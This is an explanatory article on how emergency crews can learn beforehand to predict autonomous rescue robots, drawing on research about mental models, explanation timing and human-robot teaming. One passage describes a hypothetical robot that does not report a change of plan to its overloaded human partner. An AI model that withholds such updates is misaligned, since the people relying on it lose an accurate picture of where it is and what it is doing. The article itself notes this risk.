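# Teaching emergency responders to predict autonomous robots before deployment

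## What a responder needs to know about an autonomous robot

Emergency services send robots into places that could injure or kill a person, such as collapsed buildings, burning warehouses and leaking chemical plants. An autonomous robot chooses at least some of its own actions, so the people near it have to plan around what they expect it to do. They often lack the time, and sometimes a working radio, to ask what it will do. Briefings, demonstrations, tests and drills can teach them beforehand how the robot behaves.

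Suppose a tracked robot drives into a collapsed apartment block to look for survivors. Forty metres in, the concrete cuts off the radio signal and the video freezes. The crew outside has about a minute to decide whether to wait, send a rescuer in after the robot, or send a second robot. If the first robot is programmed to drive back to the last spot with a signal, the crew should wait, because a second robot in the same narrow passage could block its way out. If the first robot stops when it loses the signal, waiting gains nothing. If it keeps searching alone, it may come back in twenty minutes with a map, and a rescuer who crawls in meanwhile may meet it in the dark.

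Engineers can make such losses of contact less common. Inverse describes robots that relay messages through other robots still in touch with the surface, and radio relays, nicknamed "bread crumbs", that a robot drops along its route. But a crew that runs out of relays still needs to know what the robot will do when it loses contact.

### Policy, reward function and mental model

A robot that loses contact with its operator may stop, return, continue or, if it is a drone, land. This is called its lost-link behaviour, and it is part of the robot's policy, the programmed or learned rule that determines which action the robot takes in each situation. An engineer may write the rule directly, for example "after ten seconds without a signal, reverse along the recorded path".

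Other robots work out their actions from a reward function, the numerical weights a robot gives to outcomes such as time, damage or battery use. Suppose the robot in the apartment block earns 10 points for each room it searches, loses 1 point per minute and loses 100 points if it gets stuck. After losing contact, it could search two more rooms in eight minutes, with a one-in-ten chance of getting stuck. The expected score is 20 − 8 − 10 = 2. Driving straight out takes four minutes at almost no risk and scores −4, so the robot carries on. If the penalty for getting stuck were 200, carrying on would score 20 − 8 − 20 = −8, and the robot would turn back. In a building where it could not get stuck, the robot would carry on with either penalty, so a crew that had only watched it there could not tell which penalty it had.

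An autonomous robot's policy is inside the machine, so a crew predicts what the robot will do from a mental model, which is what they believe about how it works. In *On Looking into the Black Box*, Rouse and Morris (1985) reviewed how several fields used the term and proposed defining a mental model by its function. It lets a person describe a system's purpose and form, explain how the system operates and what it is doing, and predict its future state. They admitted that this comes close to relabelling "knowledge", and thought the concept might be of only marginal value for that reason. For a crew outside a building, prediction is the useful part, and it is also the part that someone can check against what the robot does.

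People's mental models of a system are often wrong in consistent ways. Rouse and Morris describe four studies that used statistics to infer these models from how people controlled a system or predicted its future state. In all four, the inferred model differed systematically from the real system.

A mental model is lasting knowledge about a robot, while situation awareness is knowing what is happening now, what it means and what is likely to happen next. *First Responders' Perceptions of Semantic Information for Situational Awareness* (Ruan, Betta and colleagues, 2025) takes these three levels from the engineer Mica Endsley, who called them perception, comprehension and projection. At the apartment block, the crew perceives that the video has frozen and concludes, perhaps wrongly, that the radio has failed and the robot is intact. To project where the robot will be in five minutes, the crew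 needs a mental model, because no new information is coming out of the building.

Even with a working video link, people still have to work out much of a robot's situation for themselves. *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search* (Zhou, Twardy and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding by Burke and colleagues that professionals in disaster response drills often spent disproportionate time working out the robot's state and surroundings. They also struggled to match its camera view to their own understanding of the place.

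### Remote control, partial autonomy and full autonomy

Under remote control (teleoperation), a person commands every movement. A partly autonomous robot handles some of the work, such as keeping itself from tipping over, stopping short of obstacles, or driving to a point the operator marks on a map. A fully autonomous robot decides on its own where to go and what to do next, for instance by repeatedly heading for the edge of the area it has mapped.

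A robot can switch from one kind of control to another during a mission. The robot in the apartment block may have been under remote control until the signal failed and fully autonomous a second later. So even a remotely driven robot has at least a policy for what to do when commands stop arriving.

A robot deployment can depend heavily on the kind of control available that day. In *Lessons from the Field*, Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues (2026) describe how a robotics task force used a tracked robot to open a valve after a fire at a German chemical plant in November 2024. The valve was next to a damaged reactor holding a highly explosive, shock-sensitive gas, and the team operated the robot from more than 200 metres away. They had built a sensor box for the robot with a laser scanner, thermal cameras and software for search and exploration. But the box needed Wi-Fi, which they could not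 set up over that distance in time, and it was not hardened against corrosive air or firefighting water. They removed it and drove using only the manufacturer's cameras. The approach to the valve took about ten minutes, although the distance was short. The team judged that automatic driving to a marked point would have been particularly useful, because they knew beforehand where the reactor stood.

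### What a useful mental model contains

A responder's mental model of a robot needs five things in it.

- The robot's goal, including what it will sacrifice for that goal. A robot that is mapping a building may drive past a survivor beside whom a robot looking for people would stop.
- What it can sense. The robot at the chemical plant had cameras at the front, at the rear and on its gripper, and its operators had no other view from inside the building. A robot that detects obstacles may have no means of telling a person from a pile of rubble.
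- What it can do. The plant team tried the job on a similar valve in another building. The robot could reach the handle, 1.5 metres up, by raising itself on its flippers, but it might then have tipped over. The plant's locksmith shop made an extension for the arm instead.
- What it does when something fails. This covers lost-link behaviour, and also a dead camera, a low battery or a jammed track.
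- When it hands control back, to whom, and with how much warning. If a robot stops at a staircase to wait for its operator, and the operator believes it is still climbing, both will wait.

People can learn the first three by watching the robot on an ordinary day. The crew at the apartment block needs the last two, which are harder to learn that way because they seldom appear when the robot is working well.

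What a responder needs to know grows with the number of robots. *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots* (Chiyah Garcia, Lopes and Hastie, 2020) describes an emergency on an offshore energy platform that requires three robots: a ground robot with cameras to inspect the area, a heavier one to put out the fire, and a drone to survey the damage. Each works differently, so the operator has to keep a separate mental model of each.

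### Knowing what it will do and knowing how it works

A responder can know all five things without knowing how the robot works inside. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues use a distinction from cognitive science between a functional model, which covers what a robot does, and a structural model, which covers how it works. Knowing that the robot turns back when its battery falls to 30 per cent is functional knowledge, while knowing how its software estimates the energy it needs for the return trip is structural.

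Functional knowledge is quicker to teach and use, and it is usually enough for a decision that must be made within a minute, if the training covered the situation. Structural knowledge is most useful when the training didn't cover the situation. For example, a firefighter who knows that a robot measures distance with laser light can work out that the robot may register thick smoke as a wall, even if no instructor mentioned smoke.

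There is some evidence that explanations can improve people's understanding of both what a robot is doing and how it works. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues built MIRIAM, an assistant that answers operators' questions about remote vehicles by text or speech, and report that its explanations marginally improved both. They measured this by having participants rate statements about their own understanding, but people who feel that they understand a robot may still predict it badly.

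### Operator, commander and the responder who only meets the robot

Scholtz (2003) pointed out in *Theory and Evaluation of Human Robot Interactions* that robotics experts were, at the time, still designing most human–robot interactions for other robotics experts. Scholtz wanted designs for people who are experts in their own field but not in robotics, which describes nearly everyone at an emergency. *Problem Domains in HRI*, part of a continually updated survey of human–robot interaction, lists Scholtz's five roles: supervisor, operator, mechanic, peer and bystander. It adds a sixth, the information consumer, who uses what the robot sends back but does not control it. Three of these six roles matter most at an emergency.

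The operator drives the robot or gives it tasks, and needs all five parts of the model in some detail. Operators also learn from controlling the robot. In an experiment by Kessel and Wickens that Rouse and Morris describe, people who had trained by controlling a system manually were later better at monitoring it under automatic control than people who had trained by monitoring it. The two groups had apparently learned to watch for different signs. A commander who has watched a robot's video for as many hours as the operator may therefore have a rather different model of the robot.

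The incident commander is usually an information consumer. Zhou and colleagues write that commanders in a search for a missing person have to combine what they know about that person, coordinate several teams, revise the plan quickly and keep everyone up to date. A commander with that workload has little attention left for how a robot moves, and mostly needs to know how far to trust its reports. "No survivors found" may mean that a room is empty, or that the robot cannot detect anyone under rubble. If reports stop, the robot may be in a radio shadow or wrecked. At the chemical plant, a member of the plant's crisis team identified the right reactor and valve in the camera images, and a drone outside the building later filmed a flowmeter to confirm that the protective gas was flowing, so the team did not rely on the ground robot alone.

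Some responders only encounter the robot, such as a paramedic who meets one in a corridor or a firefighter who finds a driverless car across the road. The closest of Scholtz's roles is the bystander, though these responders have urgent work to do in the same space. They may have no control screen or radio channel to the operator, and may never have seen that model before. They need to know only whether it will stop for them, which way it will move next, and how to switch it off.

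Some researchers would have the robot do much of this work. Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues (2017), in *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming*, argue that a robotic teammate should keep a model of its human partners, including their goals, abilities and workload. In their imagined search of a damaged building, one robot tells its partner that it will search a third area. Once there, it finds that it needs equipment from the other team, so it leaves to meet the second robot halfway and then returns. It doesn't tell its partner about the detour because its model shows that the partner is already overloaded. This avoids adding to the partner's workload, but if a ceiling came down in the third area during the detour, the partner would wrongly think the robot was there. Partners of such a robot need to know in advance that it may not report a change of plan when they are busy.

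### Before, during and after

People can receive an explanation of a robot's behaviour before, during or after the event that needs explaining. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) formally defines these cases as *t*<sub>E</sub> < *t*<sub>X</sub>, *t*<sub>E</sub> = *t*<sub>X</sub> and *t*<sub>E</sub> > *t*<sub>X</sub>, where *t*<sub>E</sub> is the time of the explanation and *t*<sub>X</sub> is the time of the event.

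Emergency crews would more naturally group explanations by whether they come before, during or after a mission. Pre-deployment explanation is anything that teaches people how a robot behaves before they rely on it, whether a briefing, demonstration, test or drill. In-mission explanation is information the robot gives about its actions or reasons during the mission. In the debrief afterwards, a crew might learn from the robot's records why it turned left at the stairwell.

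An in-mission explanation can still come before the event it explains, as with a message that reads "battery at 35 per cent, turning back at 30". Such a message needs a working radio and somebody with time to read it. The crew at the apartment block has no radio link, so it can use only what it learned earlier. This is the main reason to explain early. A debrief comes too late to help that crew on this call, but it can correct their mental model before the next one.

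### How autonomous the robots are in 2026

People still drive many of the robots that emergency services use in 2026. Ruan and colleagues surveyed 22 first responders in eight countries, and most said that robot deployments were not yet very advanced and that few robots could operate fully autonomously. The sample was small and came through the researchers' own contacts, but older and younger responders agreed on this point.

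The fire service is similar. The Los Angeles City Fire Department runs a tracked firefighting vehicle, the Thermite RS3, which Scientific American's *Firefighting Robots Go Autonomous* describes as human-controlled. Fire Apparatus Magazine's *Fire Departments Adopt Robotic Technologies for Their Operations* reports that it was used at 39 commercial structure fires in three years, so it is past the trial stage. Richard Diede explains in Firehouse's *Firefighting Robots* (2026) that the department values it most for keeping crews out of places they might not survive. A robot can do that without autonomy. The autonomous firefighting robot in the Scientific American article was a student prototype that cost roughly $40,000 to $50,000 and had not yet been used on a real fire when the article appeared.

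Autonomy has not advanced much further in search work. Police forces do not yet widely use fleets of ground robots in urban searches, so Zhou and colleagues had to ask eight Virginia police officers to imagine working with one. According to *Optimizing Start Locations in Ergodic Search for Disaster Response* (2025), people also still decide where a search robot should start, which depends on knowing what each robot can and cannot do.

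Part of the delay is practical. Lichtenfeld and colleagues list unprotected hardware, radio links that fail behind steel and brick, and research software that cannot guarantee reliable operation where a fault could do damage. Another cause may persist even with better engineering. The disaster roboticist Robin Murphy told Uncrewed Systems Technology (2025) that her group had first assumed all its robots would be autonomous, but found that people and robots had to work together because disasters differ so much and the surroundings are so complex.

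If Murphy is right, partial autonomy will be the usual case for some time, and it may be the hardest kind to predict. When a robot is purely remote-controlled, a responder can mostly ask the operator what it will do next. With each assistance function, more of the robot's behavior depends on its software rather than on the operator. Collision avoidance, which the operators at the chemical plant had to do without, would have made their drive safer. But it could also stop a robot in front of a fire hose that the operator has just told it to cross, while a crew waits behind it to get through.

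## Why time pressure moves explanation to before the mission

When a robot stops in front of a fire hose, the crew waiting behind it will want to know why. The operator could explain over the radio, or the robot could display a message, but someone still has to take in the answer, and in an emergency that person may be busy with something more urgent. The human-factors researcher Christopher Miller argues that much of this explaining should happen earlier, when people have time.

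### Explanation costs attention

In *Delegation and transparency*, Miller (2014) argued that people hand work to a machine because they cannot attend to all of it themselves, or would rather not. Someone who kept track of everything the automation did, and why, would save no mental effort by using it, so people have to do without some of that information.

People tend to work better with a machine they can understand. Researchers call a machine transparent if its users can readily find out what it is doing and why, and transparency has often improved situation awareness and performance in experiments. But operators most need to understand a robot when something unexpected happens, which is often when they have the least attention to spare. If they stop to read about the robot's reasoning, they may miss something else. Sometimes jamming, bad weather or concrete cuts the link, and no message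 can arrive.

Miller's solution is "displaced transparency", which means giving people information at a different time from the action it explains. Human teams already do this. Firefighters who have planned and drilled together can work with few words because each knows roughly what the others will do. Afterwards, they can discuss who knew what and why they acted as they did, which helps them predict one another next time. A meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, which Miller cites, covered 46 samples and 2,136 people. On average, debriefs improved effectiveness by about 25 per cent over a control group. This suggests people can learn a good deal from explanations given after the event, although it isn't evidence about robots.

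### What a crew can learn beforehand

To work out which information can be given before the mission, Miller uses a model of transparency associated with the US Army Research Laboratory. It follows Endsley's three levels of situation awareness and lists what a person needs to know at each level: what the machine is doing, why, and what to expect next. For the robot in the collapsed apartment block, the levels divide roughly as follows.

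| Level | What the crew can learn beforehand | What only the mission can supply |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What is the robot doing, and what is it trying to achieve? | Its goal, its planned route and the order of its tasks | Its actual position, progress and condition |
| 2. Why is it doing that? | Its priorities and the rules by which it chooses | What its sensors are registering, such as smoke that it takes for a wall |
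| 3. What will happen next? | The next planned stage, its lost-link behaviour, its known weaknesses and how often it has failed | Which of the planned alternatives the conditions in the building will trigger |

The robot's rules and priorities are probably the most useful to teach early, because they take the longest to explain and change the least during a mission. Crews that have learned them can also work from shorter messages later. For example, a crew that knows the robot turns back at 30 per cent battery needs only the message "battery 32 per cent" to predict that it will soon turn back and to understand why.

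### A reconnaissance mission at 45 minutes

Miller illustrates the idea with a military reconnaissance mission. A supervisor and a subordinate, which could be an autonomous vehicle, agree on a plan before the subordinate leaves. It will spend the first hour travelling to the search area and the second hour searching. At the two-hour decision point, it will stay for another hour to monitor a target if it has found one, and otherwise head for the exit point.

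After forty-five minutes, the supervisor has received no messages but can still answer all three questions. The vehicle is travelling in order to reach the search area. If its speed has been steady, it has covered about three-quarters of the distance. It will start to search in fifteen minutes.

The plan also lets the supervisor infer more from each message that arrives. If the vehicle reports a target at 1 hour 20 minutes, the supervisor can predict that it will still be there at 2 hours 30. If the only message is "monitoring", sent at 2 hours 10, the supervisor can infer that the search found a target. The vehicle can usually send just its current status, or report only when it departs from the plan, whereas without a shared plan it would have to report what it was doing, why, and what it would do next.

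If a vehicle reports only departures from the plan, its silence is ambiguous. It may be following the plan, or it may have a dead radio or have overturned. A scheduled signal, say every ten minutes, would remove some of the doubt while taking little of the supervisor's attention. If a signal fails to arrive, the supervisor knows something has gone wrong and can start to reason from the vehicle's lost-link behaviour.

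The crew at the apartment block could use the same method. Before the robot enters, they might agree with its operator that it will search for ten minutes and then drive out, or drive out sooner if it loses the signal. If driving out takes at most five minutes, they should expect to see it within fifteen minutes of entering, even if it loses the signal. They then have a reason to wait for those fifteen minutes, and a reason to think the robot is stuck if it hasn't come out by the end of them.

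### Naval crews that learned to ask less

Some of the evidence that preparation can replace talk comes from naval simulations. *Team Coordination as a Model for Multi-Agent Interaction Training* (Serfaty, 1996) describes an experiment in which sixty military officers worked in teams of five in a simulated combat information centre, the room where a ship's crew tracks nearby aircraft and vessels and decides how to respond. The training taught them to coordinate implicitly as their workload rose, by anticipating what their colleagues needed and supplying it before being asked.

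The training improved the teams' performance, especially under high stress. Serfaty links the improvement to a large change in how team members communicated and anticipated one another's needs.

*The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance* (Green, 1994) examines part of this experiment more closely. Green, a naval officer who was also a participant, analysed the six teams at the Naval Postgraduate School in California. Two were control teams and received no significant training. Two learned to recognise signs of stress and adapt to them, watched videos of good and bad teamwork, and practised on the simulator. The other two had the same training and also learned to use a short situation report, which their leader gave every three minutes. After each report, the others needed to speak only if they knew something that differed from it. This reduces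 talk as Miller's agreed plan does, but the leader also keeps updating the shared picture.

Two observers scored each team from 1 to 7 on a range of behaviours, before and after the training. The trained teams' average scores rose in both low-stress and high-stress scenarios, while the control teams' barely changed. The effect of training was statistically significant (p = 0.011). The stress level of the scenario did not significantly affect the scores (p = 0.402), so the results from these six teams add little support to the finding that training matters most under stress.

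Green's significant result is also less secure than it looks. The analysis treated 24 scores as independent, but they came from only six teams, each scored by two observers in two scenarios. Scores from the same team are likely to be similar, so the p-value probably overstates the evidence.

None of these teams included a robot, so the experiment provides only limited evidence about robots. An officer who sees that a colleague is overloaded can hold back a routine report, but a robot can do this only if its designers have given it a way to recognise the overload and a rule for what to leave out.

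### What explanations cost during a task

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) provide more direct evidence on the drawbacks of explanation during a mission. They gave people a computer-controlled teammate in the video game Minecraft and varied how much it explained. Some explanations were a short phrase giving the teammate's current decision. Others were a decision tree, a diagram of the conditions the teammate checks and the action each result leads to. In the baseline, the teammate gave no explanation.

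In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each type of explanation, and the researchers interrupted them every two minutes with questions. Both the phrase and the tree improved people's understanding of how the teammate made decisions, but only the tree significantly improved their predictions of what it would do next. Neither helped people perceive what was happening, probably because they could already see both players' views.

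In the second experiment, 30 people had to build a house from 89 objects as quickly as possible. The teammate fetched and crafted materials, but only the human could build. The researchers divided the participants into 13 novices and 17 experts, based on how fast they had built the house alone. Novices finished significantly faster with the short phrase than with no explanation. With the decision tree, they were not significantly faster than with no explanation, and they were significantly slower than with the phrase. Experts were slower with explanations than without.

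The explanation that best helped people predict their teammate when they were only watching did not make anyone faster when they also had to build a house, as we would expect from Miller's argument. Paleja and colleagues suggest that the experts already had a good enough idea of what a cooperative teammate would do, so reading about it only distracted them. That is plausible, but the groups were small, and the experts were experts in Minecraft, not in this particular teammate. An experienced firefighter who has never worked with a robot might react differently.

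The participants' opinions did not match their performance. Both novices and experts rated the teammate as more intelligent and a better team member when it displayed the decision tree. A fire service that chose a robot's display based on crews' preferences could therefore end up with one that slows the crews down.

Each tree was small, with two levels of questions and four outcomes, although the teammate switched to a different tree in each of the five phases of the build. People could plausibly learn much of the content of these trees beforehand. But Paleja and colleagues used the time before each round to show participants how to read the display, and did not test whether learning the trees in advance would have given them the benefit without the distraction.

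Chiou, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Human–Robot Teaming*, used a task closer to rescue work. Sixty participants each helped a robot, secretly played by a trained researcher, search a collapsed building in Minecraft. The participant followed the robot's video feed and marked victims, blocked passages and new openings on a paper map. The two went over the robot's planned route beforehand, but each mission included four blockages and four unexpected openings that gave the robot reasons to leave it.

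The researchers divided participants into four groups of 15. One group's robot explained every departure from the plan without being asked, and another's explained only on request. A third group also had to ask for explanations, but first completed a training exercise in which they started the conversation by asking the robot a question. The last group's robot politely declined to explain anything.

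The groups did not differ significantly in the share of victims they identified correctly (p = 0.728), the accuracy of their maps (p = 0.136) or their reported workload (p = 0.424). In one comparison between two groups, people whose robot volunteered explanations drew more accurate maps than people who had practised asking (p = 0.020). This is weak evidence, because the overall test for map accuracy was not significant and the researchers did not adjust for multiple comparisons.

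Chiou and colleagues conclude that robots should volunteer information and that a moderate number of explanations works best. The second conclusion comes from an exploratory statistical model that accounted for about 21 per cent of the variation in team performance and 15 per cent of the variation in map accuracy. The model cannot show that the explanations caused the better results.

The explanations may have made so little difference because, as Chiou and colleagues point out, participants could often see the reason for a detour on the video feed. The planning session may also have reduced their effect. Everyone already knew the robot's route and goal, so even the group that got no explanations had received much of what Miller wants people to learn in advance. If so, the result fits Miller's argument but doesn't test it, since no group went without the plan.

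The experiment also shows why a crew shouldn't count on asking the robot for information. Chiou and colleagues break a request into five steps: working out what information is missing, forming the question, sending it, watching for the reply and taking it in. Information that arrives unprompted requires only the last two. In pilot trials, most participants never asked the robot for information. Participants who had practised asking did so more often during the missions, but they asked mostly about the robot's status and location rather than its reasons, and their teams did no better.

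In *Revealing unexpected effects of rescue robots' team-membership in a virtual environment*, a report on a Dutch experiment, Horsch, Smets and colleagues (2013) proposed that mental workload rose when robots behaved more like team players, as a possible explanation for their results. Their summary states the rise as fact, but they did not measure workload and recommended that later experiments do so.

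In the experiment, 38 pairs of people searched a virtual ruined office with a flying robot and a ground robot. Some pairs used the robots simply as tools and had a paper map. Others had an interactive map showing where the robots were, and for some of these pairs a researcher also simulated more active collaboration by the robots. Pairs with the paper map tended to find three victims sooner, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). A broader performance score, which included the area searched and the obstacles marked, showed no effect. Marking a victim also took more actions on the interactive map than on paper, which alone could have slowed people down.

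A firmer result is that the two people in each pair exchanged an average of 37 informative messages with the paper map, 32 with the interactive map and 20 with the fully collaborating robots. The trained naval crews had changed how they communicated and performed better, but here the pairs who talked least did not perform better. Horsch and colleagues suggest that the interactive map reduced the need to talk and that people then failed to share useful information. Talking less may be efficient when people already know what their colleagues know, but an incident commander can't assume that a quiet team is well prepared.

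Explanation during a mission can also be well worth the time and attention it takes. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, report that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent, and that letting them choose the level of transparency did not improve accuracy further. In an experiment with 34 ship's navigators, more information from a collision-avoidance system improved situation awareness without adding to mental workload. These results are evidence against a blanket rule that robots should not explain themselves during missions. They fit better with explaining the long, stable parts beforehand and leaving the short, changeable parts for the mission.

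### When the plan is no longer true

The main objection to displaced transparency is that what people learned before the mission may no longer be true when they rely on it. For example, a reconnaissance vehicle that should be three-quarters of the way to its search area may have thrown a track after ten minutes. If it has also lost contact, its supervisor will have a precise but wrong idea of where it is.

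*Building team effectiveness through adaptation*, a paper on human teams, argues that when a team's task changes, its shared mental model may no longer fit, and the team must then change how much it relies on unspoken coordination. It predicts that unspoken coordination works better while a team is acting, and open discussion works better between periods of action. For an emergency crew, that would mean briefing fully, working quietly, and pausing to talk if the plan fails.

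Miller accepts that plans go wrong and that lost contact can hide the failure, but he argues that even a broken plan makes communication easier. Suppose the reconnaissance vehicle has found a target and then develops a fuel leak. The supervisor already knows from the plan roughly where the vehicle is, how far it must travel to get home and what it was about to do. The message "fuel leak" is therefore enough for the supervisor to work out that it will have to stop monitoring the target. Someone who had never seen the plan would need a much longer report.

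This is a good answer when a short message can get through, but much weaker otherwise, because a supervisor who hasn't heard about the leak will keep expecting the vehicle to monitor its target. Good preparation might even make the mistake harder to correct. Researchers who treat explanation as model reconciliation, which means bringing two parties' mental models into line, point out that people seldom ask for explanations when they believe they already agree. A crew that feels well briefed may therefore be slow to question what it learned.

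One partial remedy is for the briefing to say when the crew should stop relying on the plan. The apartment-block crew expected to see their robot within fifteen minutes. They could agree beforehand that if it hasn't appeared by minute eighteen, they will stop assuming the passage is clear and treat the robot as a possible obstruction. This wouldn't tell them what had gone wrong, but it would stop them from acting on an outdated prediction. It wouldn't help if their knowledge of the robot was already out of date before the mission, for instance because of a software update.

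### An experiment on timing

Miller proposed an experiment to test displaced transparency, but no results appear to have been published. REFLECT, a project summarized on Inknowvation, has a similar aim. Its planned tools would spread information about automated planning systems across different phases of use, so that people can still exchange what they need when demands are high. The summary describes what the tools are meant to do but gives no evidence that they work.

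In related research, Paleja and colleagues changed the content of explanations, Chiou and colleagues changed what prompted them, and Tatasciore and colleagues changed who controlled the amount. None of these studies gave one group an explanation before the task and another group the same explanation during it, so they don't answer the question.

Such a comparison would matter most for robots with a working link to operators who have some attention to spare. Without a link, operators can't receive explanations during the mission, so they need them beforehand.

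A fair test could adapt the house-building task. One group would study the teammate's decision trees before starting, another would see them only while building, and a third would do both. The first two groups would need equal time with the trees, so that extra study couldn't explain any difference between them. The researchers would measure building time, workload and how well people predicted the teammate's next action. Partway through, they could cut off the display and change the teammate's task without warning, to see whether the people who had prepared most were the slowest to notice the change.

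## Situations in which a wrong prediction costs most

A fire service can spare only a few hours to teach its crews about a robot. It could use them to cover the situations crews will meet most often, or the ones where a wrong prediction does the most harm. Wrongly expecting a robot to turn left in an empty corridor does little harm. But if the crew at the apartment block wrongly predicts what their robot will do when it loses its link, they may send in a second robot that traps the first.

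### Adding up the cost of wrong predictions

A simple formula helps to compare the two uses of training time:

expected cost = Σ (frequency × chance of a wrong prediction × cost of the error × chance that nobody catches it in time)

Σ means multiplying the four numbers for each type of situation and adding the results. The example below uses invented numbers. Out of 100 situations, 95 are routine, and a wrong prediction causes 1 unit of harm, perhaps a minute's delay. In the other 5, the robot has lost contact, and a wrong prediction causes 100 units of harm. Nobody catches any error in time, so the last term is always 1.

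| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, routine | 95% | 80% |
| Correct predictions, lost contact | 40% | 90% |
| Correct predictions, overall | about 92% | about 81% |
| Cost of routine errors | 95 × 0.05 × 1 = 4.75 | 95 × 0.20 × 1 = 19 |
| Cost of lost-contact errors | 5 × 0.60 × 100 = 300 | 5 × 0.10 × 100 = 50 |
| Total cost | about 305 | 69 |

Operator A predicts correctly more often than Operator B, but A's mistakes do more than four times as much harm. A would still rank first on a test that weighted every situation equally.

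Operator B does better whenever a lost-contact error is more than about six times as harmful as a routine one, so this result doesn't depend on the figure of 100. Nobody can measure exactly how bad a trapped robot or an injured rescuer is, but either is surely worse than a six-minute delay.

The formula also shows that A would benefit more from training on lost contact than on routine situations. If A learned to predict every routine situation perfectly, the total would fall by less than 5. If A's score on lost contact rose only from 40 to 50 per cent, the total would fall by 50. Better monitoring could also help, since a colleague who caught four out of five of A's lost-contact errors would cut the total to about 65.

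A wrong prediction does harm only if it changes what somebody does. If the crew would wait outside whether the robot was returning or had stopped, confusing the two does no harm. Estimating the harm therefore requires knowing what decision the crew faces, not just how the robot might behave.

### Sixteen search missions

*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) gives some field evidence on when a human operator makes a difference. The researchers based their missions on the Subterranean Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA in which robots search tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces for objects. Four of the 16 missions were hour-long cave runs that the researchers analysed afterwards. The other 12 were 30-minute runs in a controlled comparison on an outdoor course in Brisbane.

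Two expert operators, each with about 100 hours of experience, took part in the comparison. In each run, three or four ground robots, some tracked and some four-legged, looked for 16 objects, including helmets, ropes and a mannequin representing a survivor. In six runs the operator could redirect the robots or drive them by hand at any time. In the other six the operator could only confirm or reject the objects the robots reported.

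The teams with an operator in control found 90 of 96 objects, against 81 for the autonomous teams, and covered about 11 per cent more ground. The operators drove the robots by hand for only about two minutes per run on average, and mostly just told them which areas to search first. They stepped in to save time, to send robots to promising areas, and to get them through narrow or rough places.

Most of the difference in objects found came from one pair of runs. Three of the six pairs ended level, according to the run-by-run lists, while in one pair the operator's team found 14 objects and the autonomous team found 7. (The lists add up to 79 objects for the autonomous teams, not 81. The gap matches two objects that an operator confirmed just after time ran out.)

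In the run with only seven finds, an added obstacle had narrowed a passage. One robot squeezed through, but its software then generated no task to take it further, and part of the course went unsearched. A safety observer also had to stop another robot for the last seven minutes because it had pulled on temporary fencing. As in the invented example, a rare situation accounted for much of the loss.

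Operators also took longer to look at a robot's detection when they were directing the robots, an average of 1 minute 43 seconds compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they weren't. In the first run, a robot detected the mannequin after 43 seconds, but the operator didn't look at the image until almost eleven minutes into the run. The researchers hadn't asked for fast reviews, and the operator always did the autonomous run second, on the same course, so familiarity may explain some of the difference. With a real survivor, though, a ten-minute delay could matter more than a few extra objects.

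Safety observers made two emergency stops that counted as safety events in the runs with an operator in control, and three in the autonomous runs. Those numbers are too small to show which was safer. One operator recalled an earlier cave run, outside the comparison, in which operators took over because they lacked confidence in the software, then rolled the robots over and damaged them.

After watching the autonomous runs, both operators said they had underestimated the robots. One had expected the routes the robots chose to leave too little time to cover the course, and later said, "I think I predicted incorrectly." This operator had about 100 hours of experience, but an operator who keeps stepping in rarely finds out what the robot would have done alone.

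The experiment had two operators and six pairs of runs, so it can't give a reliable estimate of how much an operator adds. Its interviews are more useful here because they describe specific moments when an operator's expectations mattered.

### Five situations to teach first

**Lost contact.** In routine work, crews seldom see how a robot behaves when it loses its link, so they are likely to predict it wrongly, and without a signal nobody can correct the mistake. Robinson and colleagues placed radio relays around the course beforehand, so their comparison tests this situation only weakly. Their robots could continue exploration tasks that other robots had left unfinished, and they periodically drove back towards the base to exchange data. A crew that didn't know this might mistake ten minutes of silence for a breakdown when the robot was searching as designed.

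**Handover of control.** After the robot in the poor run passed the obstacle, the operator thought someone had to drive it a little further before its software would generate new tasks. An operator who handed back control as soon as the robot was clear might therefore have left it standing there, and could easily not notice while looking after several robots. One operator explained that driving a robot by joystick leaves no attention for anything else. The same operator said that a robot with a motor fault gave no warning, and found out only by checking it and seeing that it hadn't moved.

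A firefighter who wrongly expects a robot to stop has perhaps a second or two to get out of its way, and in a narrow corridor there may be no room to do so. In the Brisbane runs, a safety observer with an emergency stop followed each robot, and one operator admitted paying little attention to safety because the observers were there. But one four-legged robot still walked onto another before somebody stopped it. In a collapsed building there would often be no observer, so the same wrong prediction would be more likely to injure someone.

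Wrong predictions are especially serious when a robot is near the limit of its abilities. The four-legged robots couldn't stand up again after a fall, so one bad step could end a robot's mission and leave it blocking the route. One operator explained that the robot's sensors didn't show the gaps between large rocks in enough detail to reveal that a foot could get stuck, a danger the operator knew from experience. A responder who has seen the robot climb a ramp may assume it can also cross rubble, and discover the mistake only when it falls.

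An operator deciding whether to override a robot has to predict both what the robot will do if left alone and how well a person would do instead. The operators in the cave run got this wrong, and the robots rolled over. The opposite mistake is to leave a robot alone when it is about to fail. *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State News, 2025) reports researchers' warning that good AI performance and brief training aren't enough to make people's decisions safe. The researchers recommend testing people and algorithms together, including when the algorithm performs badly.

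### Errors that people can learn to expect

An operator can more easily decide when to override a robot if its failures follow a pattern. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea in a simple factory game. An AI called Marvin recommended whether to label each object on an assembly line defective. The player could accept the recommendation or press a button to get the right answer instead.

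Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents, and using the button earned nothing. If *p* is the chance that Marvin is right, accepting pays on average 4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) cents, which is positive only when *p* is above 80 per cent. The researchers had generated the correct labels at random, so players could not judge the objects themselves. To earn money, they had to learn when Marvin made mistakes.

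The researchers recruited 25 online workers for each version of the game and varied three things.

- *How simple the pattern was.* Players scored higher when Marvin failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles.
- *How many features the objects had.* Scores generally fell as players saw more features, because there were more possible patterns to consider.
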